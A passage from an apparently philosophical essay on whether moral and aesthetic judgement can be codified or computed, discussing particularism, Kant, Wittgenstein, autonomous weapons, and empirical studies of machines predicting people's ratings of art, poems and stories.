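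Dancy's opponents can add conditions to their principles. For example, they can say that a promise binds only if it was made freely and wasn't a promise to do something immoral. Dancy answers that the expanded formula is no longer a reason for doing anything. Maria helps her brother because she promised, not because she promised and nobody forced her to promise. The absence of force is only what he calls an enabling condition, which allows the promise to count as a reason.

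The distinction between reasons and enabling conditions is sensible, but it matters more for explaining verdicts than for producing them. A program that listed every enabling condition along with every reason could explain poorly why Maria should go and still give the right verdict on whether she should. Dancy's opponents, the generalists, similarly argue that reasons could vary from case to case in ways that someone could codify. Dancy has replied that any principles that fit would be cosmic accidents, but an engineer could still use them if they were reliable.

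In a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, Chappell (2005) points out that particularism has to claim more than that people shouldn't make moral decisions "mechanically" or "algorithmically". Almost everyone agrees with that. Ross did, and so do most utilitarians, who seldom recommend calculating total happiness before every choice.

### Rules for applying rules

Kant made another argument, about rules in general, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). A doctor may know all the rules of medicine and still fail to recognise that her patient has the disease they describe. We could give her another rule for recognising it, but she would then have to recognise when that rule applied. If every application of a rule required another rule, nobody could ever apply one. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise and sharpen with examples, but cannot learn from instructions.

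The regress shows that people must at some point apply a rule without consulting another, but machines do this too. The first instruction of Norton's adding machine was to erase any A it read in state 1. The machine needs no second instruction for recognising an A, because its builder made it so that an A under the head causes the erasing. In a person, the regress presumably ends similarly, with something her nervous system simply does.

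Kant's argument is a bigger problem for a programmer who wants to write the rules of medicine in ordinary language. "If the patient has a suspicious rash, order a blood test" is useless to a machine that can't identify a suspicious rash. The programmer must either define a suspicious rash by features the machine can detect or find another way to make the machine respond to rashes as doctors do. For decades, programmers mostly tried the first approach, which is difficult for the reason Kant gave.

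McDowell relied on a related argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher shows a pupil how to keep adding 2, and the pupil continues correctly to 1,000 but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. He insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit both his rule and the teacher's, and he could also misunderstand any explanation she offers. McDowell inferred that we go on in the same way as one another because we share interests, feelings and a sense of what is similar to what, not because a formula in the mind compels us. If that is true even of arithmetic, we have no right to demand a formula before we call a kind person's conduct rational.

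Wittgenstein's argument works well as a defence of kind people, but if it showed that machines can't make moral judgements, it would also show that they can't add 2 to 1,000, which every pocket calculator can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on generalism makes a similar point that basing particularism on Wittgenstein's argument would make it true of every subject in which people apply concepts, not just morality.

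### The argument against autonomous weapons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that morality is not codifiable.

1. An autonomous weapon could exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement were codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So no autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement.

They add that whoever decides to kill in war ought to be capable of moral judgement, which gives us a serious reason not to use such weapons. They don't regard this reason as absolute. A weapon might be better than soldiers at detecting who is a combatant, or might react faster, and if it made far fewer mistakes of these kinds, that could outweigh the objection. (They also have a separate argument, about the motives with which soldiers ought to act.)

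Purves and colleagues spend most of their effort on the second premise. They cite McDowell and Dancy, and philosophers who believe in moral principles but think that applying them takes judgement. John Stuart Mill, for example, wrote that human affairs are too complicated for rules of conduct without exceptions. Purves and colleagues don't commit themselves on what judgement requires instead of rules, but say it might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and verdicts to each other. They think that a computer can have none of these, partly because the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a computer's explicit instructions could never capture the unspoken know-how that people rely on. If they are right, they say, no future machine can have them either.

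The argument is valid only if "codifiable" means the same thing in both premises. If it means that people can write morality down as a usable list of principles, McDowell and Dancy support the second premise well. But the first premise then becomes doubtful, because a machine can acquire a skill whose rules nobody can state, as face recognition shows.

Suppose instead that "codifiable" means that some algorithm would give the right verdicts. The first premise is then much more plausible, at least for a weapon that runs on an ordinary computer. But McDowell and Dancy offer little support for the second. They were writing about principles that a thoughtful person could formulate and follow, and a billion numerical weights are not principles of that kind. The argument succeeds only if the meaning of "not codifiable" changes to "not computable" partway through.

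The original pattern of argument would bridge the gap if a competent judge could find, for every algorithm, a case that defeated it, since moral verdicts would then be uncomputable. But the evidence for this is that people have found exceptions to very short lists of rules, such as the Ten Commandments, which is weak support for a claim about all possible programs. The judge's success also wouldn't distinguish machines from people, since a competent judge can usually find a case that another competent judge gets wrong.

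Turing discussed a similar argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights. A driver should stop at red and go at green, but a fault could make both appear together. Stopping may be safest, but it may cause another difficulty later. Turing opposed the argument that a person with a complete set of rules of conduct would be no better than a machine, that people have no such rules, and that they therefore aren't machines. This is a fallacy. Everyone who has swum the Channel can swim, but it doesn't follow that people who haven't swum it can't.

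Turing suspected that people find the argument persuasive because they confuse rules of conduct with what he called laws of behaviour. "Stop if you see red lights" is a rule of conduct, which a driver can know and obey. "If you pinch him he will squeak" is a law of behaviour, which applies to a man whether or not he has heard of it. Someone governed by a complete set of such laws would be a sort of machine, but our failure to write a complete rulebook of conduct doesn't show that no such set exists.

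Failing to find the laws behind judgement doesn't show that there are none. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to study its replies and predict the next one. An onlooker might have said that the program followed no rule, as people say of good judgement.

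### A game of bluff

A small example makes it easier to see what holism implies for a machine. Saying something false is normally wrong, but Tsu (2009), in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie*, argues that a lie isn't wrong even to a slight degree in "Bluffing", a Taiwanese card game in which telling lies is part of the game. We can imagine a stricter game in which each player must misstate her card and the others try to guess it. A player who names her card correctly spoils the round for everyone.

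Let F be 1 if a statement is false and 0 if it is true. Let G be 1 if the speaker is making a move in the game and 0 if she is talking normally. Together, F and G give four cases.

| Statement | Setting | F | G | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Ordinary talk | 0 | 0 | fine |
| False | Ordinary talk | 1 | 0 | wrong |
| True | The game | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| False | The game | 1 | 1 | fine |

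The simplest kind of moral calculator gives each feature a fixed weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and returns "wrong" if the total is above some threshold. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. To get all four verdicts right, the calculator would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- true, ordinary talk: 0 ≤ *t*
- false, ordinary talk: *a* > *t*
- true, in the game: *b* > *t*
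- false, in the game: *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

Adding the two middle lines gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*. This contradicts the last line, so no weights and threshold will work, even if we allow negative weights.

Dancy is therefore right that we can't always judge by giving each consideration a fixed weight and adding. But the calculator needs only one more term, the product of the two features. The score

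F + G − 2FG

is 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four cases, so a threshold of ½ gives every verdict correctly. Changing a statement from true to false changes the score by 1 − 2G, which is +1 in ordinary talk and −1 in the game. The formula thus has a consideration that changes sides according to the context, which is what holism describes, and a schoolchild could compute it.

The barn painting from the beginning has the same structure. A canvas with neither the barn nor the red figure is balanced, though dull. Adding only the barn on the left or only the figure at the far right makes it lopsided, in opposite directions. Adding both balances it again, at least for some viewers. A fixed sum of weights for the barn and the figure can't produce these four verdicts either, but adding the same product term can.

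A particularist will say that the example is too tidy, and will think of another case. Suppose a player smells smoke in the middle of a round and uses her turn to tell the others that the house is on fire. She has spoken truly in the game, and she was right to. If E is 1 in an emergency, and we assume that only the truth will do in emergencies, the score becomes

F + G − 2FG − GE + 2FGE.

The particularist then thinks of an emergency in which the truth would cause a panic, and the formula needs another term. For any finite number of yes-or-no features, a formula with a weight for every possible product of them can reproduce any set of verdicts. But the number of weights doubles with each extra feature, so a long list of features is unworkable unless most of the weights are zero.

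So holism about a fixed list of features cannot make verdicts uncomputable, though it could make them intractable. To show that verdicts are uncomputable, the particularist must also claim that the list of features that might matter is endless. Some generalists deny this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they argue that a wise person can cope with new situations only if the considerations that can be reasons, and those that can enable or defeat reasons, are finite in number. Their critics reply that wise people don't always cope, and may fail in utterly unfamiliar circumstances.

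Even if the list of morally relevant features were endless, that would not show that moral judgement can't be computed, because a program can start from letters or pixels instead of a list of features. If a person can describe what matters about a case in English, then what matters is some pattern among 26 letters, a few punctuation marks and spaces. There are infinitely many such patterns, but a finite program can handle infinitely many cases, as one that adds whole numbers does.

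### Can anyone learn a concept that has no pattern?

Moral verdicts might still be computable in a way that nobody could discover, like the replies of Turing's program. But children do learn to tell right from wrong. The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith based their reply to the particularists on this fact in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000).

These arguments begin with how descriptive information changes our moral judgements. We hear that someone broke a promise, and we think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we decide she acted rightly. Later we find out that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first verdict. Each of these facts could be reported without using any moral words.

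In rough outline, the argument starts from a claim most particularists accept, that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Each of us learned the word "right" from a limited number of examples, and we can now apply it to acts nobody has discussed with us. If right acts had no descriptive pattern in common, we could only have memorised the examples, and they wouldn't have helped us judge new cases. So there must be a pattern, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state.

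Jackson and colleagues can accept that a feature may count differently in different cases, since the bluffing game has a pattern. But they reject the idea that the variation follows no pattern at all.

One answer is that only someone who shares our concerns can see the pattern. Funny remarks may have nothing in common except that they amuse people like us, so a Martian who studied the wording of jokes would never learn to tell which remarks are funny. Dancy instead compares moral judgement to understanding the word "and". Someone who understands it has mastered a range of uses, such as "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", which may share no core meaning. He thinks an experienced judge similarly knows what kinds of difference cruelty can make.

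Both comparisons are plausible, but neither shows that machines can't make these judgements. If funny remarks are those that produce a certain response in people, the response has a pattern, and a machine with enough examples might learn to predict it. Language models now use the word "and" as competently as anyone.

The legal philosopher John Danaher made the corresponding objection to the argument about weapons. He argued that Purves and colleagues assume a programmer would have to spell out the principles of morality, when a machine might instead learn to judge from examples. Danaher admitted that this approach has problems, but thought it unwise to declare what artificial intelligence could never do, since such declarations "have a tendency to be disproven".

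The philosopher Marcello Guarini had already tried it on a small scale in 2006, partly to test Dancy's ideas. He trained a simple neural network on short descriptions of cases of killing and allowing to die, together with the verdicts of 60 college students, but gave it no moral principles. According to Graff, the network extended the students' verdicts to new cases "with some accuracy".

Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how a person could classify cases without principles. Guarini came to doubt that the networks support such a radical view. When we argue by analogy, we have to say how two cases are alike and how closely, and he thought that short, imperfect principles help us do this. A standard such as "killing for money is worse than killing in self-defence" can be useful without determining every verdict. His experiment was also tiny, and it shows only that a program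 without explicit moral rules can pick up some regularities in moral verdicts.

### Learning without a shared form of life

Graff accepts that a neural network avoids the problem of codifying morality, but thinks it instead faces Wittgenstein's problem that any finite set of examples fits indefinitely many patterns. People mostly settle on the same pattern because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which includes their biology, upbringing and sense of what is alike, outrageous or funny. A network has no such background, so it may continue the pattern in a way no human would.

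Suppose a machine has seen every case in the bluffing game example except a true statement made during the game. The score F + G − 2FG fits the three cases it has seen, but so does the simpler score F − FG. The two scores disagree about whether a player who names her card truthfully does wrong, and the machine can't tell from its examples which score is correct. A child who has played a few games would know at once that the first is, because she understands that the player has ruined the fun.

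Graff's own example is a robot that looks after a patient who must not eat gluten and sometimes forgets this. The robot learns from its training to step in when he is about to buy bread. Then the shop starts selling gluten-free bread, and the robot stops him from buying that too. It had learned to respond to things that look like bread, while a human carer would have understood that the aim was to protect his health. Graff also mentions that some image classifiers changed their label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon" after alterations that people could hardly see.

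More data would help, but Graff expects it to help less in ethics than it has with pictures and language. A photograph contains everything that an image classifier needs, whereas a moral decision may depend on a tone of voice or on memories that two people share, which are hard to put into a training example. Society also changes. When recreational drones became common, people could usually tell when a drone's presence mattered morally, but a network trained on older cases might not be able to.

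These risks are real, but Graff concedes that a trained machine could in principle do the right thing as often as good people do, or more often. He objects that we couldn't know this beforehand. A record of correct verdicts isn't enough, in his view, because the next case may be one like the gluten-free loaf. With a person we have other evidence. We can ask for her reasons, hear from her voice whether she understands what she did, and correct her by asking how she would feel in someone else's place.

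Part of this has dated quickly. Graff wrote that we can't ask a neural network to imagine a situation from another person's point of view, and can only retrain it. People now ask language models to do this every day, and the models answer and explain their verdicts at length. Graff could fairly reply that fluent reasons from a machine may not be evidence of what they would indicate in a person. But that is a question about how far the machine's explanations match its conduct, which researchers can investigate and Wittgenstein's argument doesn't settle.

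Graff would allow machines to make some moral decisions, in areas where personal relationships matter little and we don't want officials to use discretion. After a disaster, hospitals in many countries already use checklists or decision trees to choose whom to treat first. As a warning, he describes the Dutch tax office, which between 2004 and 2019 falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of child benefit fraud. Many had only made mistakes on their forms. Some politicians and journalists partly blamed the officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms, which left them too little freedom to consider each family's case.

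### Wise adults and nice teenagers

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons concede more than Graff does about what machines can learn, but they set a stricter limit. Aristotle distinguished good habits from practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation when habit isn't enough. A nice teenager may have good habits. She wants to do right and does so in ordinary situations, but she lacks a wise adult's ability to tell when to break a rule and what to do instead. Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that machine learning could produce the moral equivalent of a nice teenager, but deny that it could go further.

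Groff and Symons think wisdom is needed most when values conflict. Suppose you have always wanted to hear a certain band, but the concert would mean staying overnight, and you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums while he is away. Many adults would forgive you for going, but a teenager might insist that a promise is a promise. Groff and Symons expect a machine to resemble the teenager, because it has no way of ranking a promise against a lifelong wish.

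Their argument for this is another regress. Engineers could train a machine on examples of respect for individuals and on examples of fairness. In a hospital short of beds, respect and fairness may conflict, so the machine would need a third set of examples to learn which takes priority. But then something would have to determine when to rely on the third set.

The regress starts only if the engineers teach each value separately. They could instead give the machine whole cases with the verdicts that wise people reached after weighing everything, as Guarini did with his students. The score for the bluffing game handles the conflict between honesty and the rules of the game with a product term, so it needs no instruction about which should come first or when to apply the term.

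Groff and Symons would answer that practical wisdom isn't a matter of generalising from past cases, however rich they are. They describe it as a power that by definition can't be reduced to a program or to regular sequences of stimulus and response. The only rule that covers it is to do what the wise person would do, which doesn't help a programmer. They acknowledge that this view commits them to a particular metaphysics, in which the powers of things are basic and not every power shows itself in regularities, and that their argument won't persuade a Kantian or a utilitarian.

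The argument also won't persuade anyone who thinks that a wise person's brain obeys physical laws that a computer can simulate. If wisdom is uncomputable by definition, we have to ask whether anybody has it. We call people wise because of what they say and do in difficult cases, which is evidence that they judge well, not that their judgement follows no regular pattern. A machine that judged well about the geraniums, the hospital beds and many new conflicts might still lack Aristotle's wisdom as Groff and Symons define it, but their comparison to a teenager would no longer fit.

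## Studies that predict what people find beautiful

Sibley doubted that someone without taste could learn to guess reliably what other people would call delicate. Researchers have since built programs that learn to make such guesses from examples, and can measure how often the programs are right. Most of these researchers ask people how much they like something, which Kant would have distinguished from judging it beautiful.

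### Order divided by complexity

In 1933 the American mathematician George David Birkhoff published a formula for the beauty of an object, M = O/C, where O is its order and C its complexity. *Birkhoff’s Aesthetic Measure* (Douchová, 2015) explains that, in Birkhoff's view, it takes effort to perceive a complex object, and any symmetry or harmony we find in it rewards that effort. Birkhoff thought the ratio applied to every art, but he defined order and complexity separately for each narrow class of objects, such as vases or melodies.

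For polygons, the formula is

M = (V + E + R + HV − F) / C.

C is the number of straight lines on which the edges lie. V is 1 if the left half mirrors the right half, and 0 otherwise. E is 1 if the shape looks well balanced, and 0 or −1 if it doesn't. R gives up to 3 points to shapes that look the same after a partial turn. HV is 2 if every edge is horizontal or vertical, 1 if the edges fit a looser grid, and 0 if they fit none. F subtracts up to 2 points for faults such as very sharp angles.

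| Polygon | V | E | R | HV | F | C | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Rectangle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Equilateral triangle | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.17 |
| Six-pointed star | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

The star's twelve edges lie on only six lines. No polygon scores higher than a square with a horizontal base. Birkhoff presented this as a sort of theorem, but warned that such mathematics becomes "a mere game if carried too far".

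Psychologists soon asked volunteers which shapes they liked, and the answers mostly didn't match Birkhoff's formula. Harold McWhinnie, who reviewed these experiments in 1968, noted that they had measured people's preferences rather than their judgements of the object. Douchová thinks the negative results therefore need another look. Someone can judge one tile to be better designed and still like another more. But if preferences aren't evidence for or against the formula, its defenders need other evidence, and Birkhoff relied on his own sense of which objects were beautiful.

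In *On the beauty of vases*, Hübner and Ufken (2023) tested Birkhoff's formula for vases, which counts how many distances along the outline are in a ratio of exactly 1:1 or 1:2. Sixty people, mostly students, rated drawings of 25 vases on a scale from 1 to 100. The average ratings ranged from 15 to 71, but the formula gave the vases only two different scores. The correlation between scores and average ratings was 0.20, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly in step and 0 that they are unrelated. With only 25 vases, a correlation that low could easily be due to chance.

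Hübner and Ufken then fitted a formula of their own, using each vase's width and curvature, the squares of these, and their products. It accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. The formula needed the products because a strong curve that suits a wide vase leaves a slim one with hardly any neck. The product term in the score for the bluffing game serves the same purpose. However, the formula has nine adjustable numbers, all fitted to the same 25 vases, so it would probably be less accurate for new ones.

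### The noise ceiling

People disagree about beauty, so even the best possible program would get some ratings wrong. Suppose ten visitors to a gallery say whether each of four paintings is balanced, and a program has to give one verdict per painting.

| Painting | "Balanced" | "Not balanced" | Most visitors the program can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barn and red figure | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Harbour | 9 | 1 | 9 |
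| Two horses | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Bowl of pears | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The program can match at most 30 of the 40 verdicts, or 75 per cent, by giving the majority's verdict every time. This maximum is called the noise ceiling. A program that matches 27 verdicts is right 67.5 per cent of the time, which is nine-tenths of the ceiling.

A program with data on each visitor could make a different prediction for each of them and be right more than 75 per cent of the time. Its accuracy would still be limited, because people are inconsistent. If Maria gives her usual answer nine times out of ten and the opposite answer otherwise, for no discernible reason, no program can predict her answers with more than 90 per cent accuracy on average.

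When hundreds of people rate a painting, their individual quirks largely cancel out, so another few hundred people would give it nearly the same average. A program can therefore be very good at predicting average ratings but poor at predicting any one person's rating.

### How much taste is shared

*Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) argued that experts on facial attractiveness had made a related mistake. They had concluded that people largely share the same standards, based on high values of a statistic called Cronbach's alpha in studies of faces. But alpha measures how reliable the average rating is, and it rises with the number of raters. If the ratings of any two people have a correlation of only 0.25, alpha is 0.77 for ten raters and 0.94 for fifty, although the fifty agree with one another no more than the ten do.

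To measure how much of taste is private, researchers have to separate lasting differences between people from inconsistency in each person's own ratings, for instance by asking the same people twice. In three experiments, Hönekopp found that private and shared taste contributed about equally to judgements of faces.

Agreement also depends on what people are looking at. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared ratings of faces, landscapes, building interiors and exteriors, and artworks. People agreed a good deal about faces and landscapes but much less about buildings and art. They were about equally consistent with their own earlier ratings for every kind of image, so the disagreement about art comes from fairly stable differences in taste rather than careless answers.

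*Beautiful Nature* (2018), a press release about the same research from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, exaggerates when it says that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite. In a set of images named after Vessel, the average correlation between one person's beauty ratings and the average of everyone else's was 0.575 for landscapes and 0.275 for art. The figure for art would have been negative if people's favourites had been one another's least favourites.

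Vessel suggests that we agree about faces and landscapes because our judgements of them affect everyday decisions, while most people's opinions of paintings have few practical consequences. This explanation is plausible, but the ratings don't test it. A program can still predict a person's private taste if that taste is stable and the program learns about that person, as Maria's cook did.

### Thirteen features of a painting

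In *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020) tried to predict how much people would like particular paintings. (A later version was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2021.) They used 1,001 paintings, including impressionist, cubist and abstract works. Seven people rated all of them in the laboratory on a four-point scale, and 1,359 people online rated about 60 each.

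The researchers reduced each painting to thirteen numbers. A computer measured nine features, which included contrasts of colour and brightness, the size of the largest region, and whether there was a person in the picture. The other four were whether the painting was abstract or concrete, still or dynamic, cold or hot, and negative or positive in mood. Thirteen people with experience of art rated every painting on these four, and the researchers used the averages. The predicted liking was then a weighted sum of all thirteen numbers:

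liking = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₃*f*₁₃.

The features *f* depend on the painting, and the weights *w* depend on the person. For example, someone who likes abstract art may have a negative weight on concreteness.

For all seven people in the laboratory, the formula predicted ratings of unseen paintings better than chance, even when the researchers set its weights using only the online volunteers' ratings. It also worked within each genre, so its success wasn't only due to most people preferring impressionism to cubism. A version using only features a computer could measure did somewhat worse, but still better than chance. After the researchers trained that version on 382 new volunteers' ratings of 716 photographs, it could also predict ratings of paintings.

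When the researchers fitted weights to each online volunteer separately, the volunteers fell into three groups. About 78 per cent liked concrete images such as scenery, 15 per cent liked abstract art and fields of colour, and 7 per cent liked dynamic pictures such as cubist ones.

Caltech Magazine's *The Art of Predicting Tastes in Art* (2021) said that a simple program could accurately predict which paintings a person would like. It would have been safer to say that the program predicted this better than chance. In Caltech's *Computers predict people's tastes in art*, the senior researcher, John O'Doherty, said that the method had not explained some of what is unique to each person's taste, which he thought might depend on what a painting means to them or on their past experience. For example, a person who grew up beside a grey barn may love the barn painting for a reason that the thirteen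 numbers could not capture.

The formula only adds up weighted features, so it is also too simple for some of the judgements that interested Sibley, such as whether the barn painting is balanced. Its success shows that adding up features can account for some of what people like about paintings. It comes close to a written set of rules for taste, though a very incomplete one.

### What the network had learned

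Iigaya and colleagues next tried a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs. They retrained only its last three layers, using the paintings' average ratings, without giving it the thirteen features. It predicted ratings about as accurately as the formula had.

They then examined the network's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the picture and the answer. For each layer, they tried to recover features of the painting from the activity there. They succeeded with all 23 features they had considered before narrowing their list. Early layers held the most information about simple features such as average colour, and later layers held more about whether a painting was concrete or dynamic. Even the layers trained only to recognise objects contained information about how much people would like the painting.

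We can recover a feature from a network even if the network doesn't use it to predict ratings. Still, the finding makes it less surprising that the network can predict taste, because a program that can recognise what is in a picture already contains much of the relevant information.

Iigaya and colleagues also scanned the brains of six people while each rated 1,000 paintings. Early visual areas mostly tracked simple features and later ones more complex features, in roughly the same order as the network's layers. This is some evidence that a similar process occurs in people, though it doesn't address what it is like to enjoy a painting.

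In *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, a commentary on the published paper, Zhang and Kreiman mention the sceptical reply that machines have no preferences of their own. The network had to learn from people's ratings. But Zhang and Kreiman add that people probably also learn some of their taste from examples, which come from parents, teachers and social media.

### Better predictions of the average

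Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, repeated this kind of test with two sets of images, of 900 and 562 pictures, and 180 neural networks, nearly all trained only on visual tasks. For each network, they fitted a simple formula that predicted ratings from its internal activity.

The smaller set shows how researchers use a noise ceiling. The average object-recognition network's predictions had a correlation of 0.671 with people's average beauty ratings. The ceiling, which Conwell and colleagues estimated by comparing the averages of two halves of the raters, was 0.862. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that it accounts for, so the network explained

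0.671² / 0.862² ≈ 0.61,

or 61 per cent of the variation that any model could have explained. Over both sets of images, and including ratings of how pleasant and how exciting the pictures were, the best purely visual network reached 73 per cent. The best version of CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with their captions, reached 87 per cent.

In the smaller set, the typical network's predictions were closer to the group average than any individual person's ratings were. The networks had an advantage in this comparison because Conwell and colleagues had fitted the predictions to the average, while each person was only giving their own opinion.

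Predicting individuals' ratings was much harder. In the larger set, the average correlation between predicted and actual beauty ratings was 0.43, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in a person's ratings. The correlation ranged from slightly below zero for the least predictable person to 0.67 for the most predictable. The networks did best with people whose taste was typical.

Art was also harder to predict than other kinds of image. The typical network's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with average ratings of faces but only 0.45 with average ratings of art, mainly because people agree less about art. The best CLIP network explained an estimated 92 per cent of the explainable variation in the art ratings. But the margin of error ran from 64 to 120 per cent, and more than 100 per cent is impossible, so we can say little more than that the network explained most of the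 variation.

*Loving Vincent*, an animated film made from oil paintings, showed the same pattern. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* describes an experiment in which people rated the beauty of films from moment to moment. Formulas based on visual features predicted ratings from people whose own ratings had not been used to fit them, but less accurately for *Loving Vincent* than for *Home*.

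Conwell and colleagues conclude that how we feel about a picture may depend more on perception, and less on bodily reactions or deliberate thought, than many psychologists have assumed. Their networks have no feelings, so the results also show that a program can predict a feeling without having it. They do not show whether a program could judge beauty without taking any pleasure in it.

### From ratings to criticism

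Multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text and answer in words, can attempt more of what a critic does. *AesTest* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave such models ten kinds of multiple-choice task, on subjects including composition, style and emotional effect. Both general models and models specially trained to assess images had significant difficulty.

A good critique of a photograph can take many forms, unlike the answer to a multiple-choice question. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compares people's critiques of 1,227 photographs on a Reddit forum with critiques by nine models, including GPT-5.5. Four AI judges all preferred the strongest models' critiques to the human ones. For the smallest models, however, one judge preferred the model's critique in 9 per cent of pairs and another preferred it in 81 per cent of the same pairs, so at least some of the judges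 must have been a poor guide to quality.

The AI judges and two human annotators agreed much more closely about whether the critiques made the same points. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means roughly "mostly different", every model's average similarity to the human critiques was between 1.81 and 2.59. Low similarity isn't necessarily a fault, since two good critics may notice different things. But the models also commented on nearly every aspect of each photograph, while people picked out a few. Someone who posts a photograph probably wants to know its main flaw, such as a lamp post directly behind the subject's head, and doesn't need a paragraph each on light, colour and texture.

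### Poems and stories that readers prefer

Writing something that people like is a different task from judging what others have written. In 2024 the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published an experiment with poems by ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. More than 1,600 people tried to tell which were which, and they were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, other readers rated the AI poems higher than the poets' poems on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. These readers gave lower ratings to poems they believed were by an AI, whether or not they were.

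Most of these readers were not experts. Porter and Machery suggest that they liked the AI poems because the poems were easier to understand, and that they mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. The model is several generations out of date, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. It showed that a program could please ordinary readers, but did not test whether the program could tell a good poem from a bad one.

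In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared expert and lay readers. Writers with graduate training in creative writing, and several AI models, wrote short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Both groups of readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from ordinary instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while lay readers' preferences were mixed. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors. After this training, the experts preferred the AI passages too, both as imitations and as writing.

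The first result shows how much a verdict on machine writing can depend on who counts as a competent judge. If only lay readers had taken part, the models would have seemed roughly equal to trained writers. The second result casts doubt on the claim that experts will always detect something lifeless in machine prose. But these were short passages in borrowed styles, and writing a good novel requires inventing a style and sustaining it for hundreds of pages.

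### Models as literary judges

In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty and colleagues had ten creative writing experts assess 48 stories by answering fourteen yes-or-no questions about each. They put the same questions to language models, and none of the models' assessments correlated positively with the experts'.

In 2025 Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu assembled 4,729 human judgements about which of two pieces of writing was better. Leading general-purpose models barely did better than guessing. A model the researchers trained on professional writers' edits agreed with the human judgements 74 per cent of the time. *LitBench*, published the same year by Daniel Fein and colleagues, tested models against readers' votes on pairs of Reddit stories. The best general-purpose model agreed with the votes 73 per cent of the time, and specially trained models reached 78 per cent.

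These two tests used different texts and different standards, so we can't tell from them whether popularity is easier to predict than quality. The models are also old, so the figures don't show the limits of current ones. But the tests show that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other, since general models were already writing prose that many readers liked.

A good judge can, however, improve a writer by picking the best of many attempts. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu tried a modest version of this by having their trained model choose among several AI drafts. Experienced writers preferred its choices 66 per cent of the time.

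### Whose taste sets the standard?

A program that perfectly predicts a group's average ratings has learned what the group likes on average, but this doesn't show that the group likes the right things. The Scottish philosopher David Hume discussed this problem in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), where he accepted that beauty depends on people's responses but denied that all responses are equally good.

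Hume adapted a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. A program trained on the crowd's average opinion would not have reported the leather or the iron.

The key proves that the men could detect things others missed, but not that the wine was good. Hume's standard for that was the joint verdict of ideal critics, who have good sense and delicate taste, have practised, have compared many works, and are free from prejudice. We could try to apply his standard by training a program on such critics' ratings instead of the public's. A machine can compare more works than any person, and it may detect finer details.

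Somebody would still have to choose the critics. If we choose them because they admire the best works, we must already know which works are best. Hume replied that whether someone has the qualities of a good critic is a question of fact. That seems right for practice and comparison, which we can check without deciding whether the critic's verdicts are correct. Prejudice is much harder to check for, particularly when nearly everyone shares it.

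Hume also accepted that some differences in taste are blameless. In his example, a man's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. On Hume's view, there may be no single correct ranking of the three, so a program would do better to take the reader's age into account than to rank them by their average rating.

Hume's own judgement shows the risk of relying on the experts of one period. He thought that calling John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as claiming that a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Many later critics have thought Bunyan the greater writer. If they are right, a program trained on the critics Hume respected might have predicted those critics' verdicts perfectly and still been wrong about Bunyan.

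## Experiments comparing machine and human moral verdicts

Researchers who compare moral verdicts from machines and people must choose which people to use, much as Hume had to choose which critics could set the standard of taste. Most have recruited volunteers or paid workers online, often in the United States. Some experiments test how well a program predicts these people's verdicts. In others, people rate moral advice without knowing whether a machine wrote it.

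### Delphi

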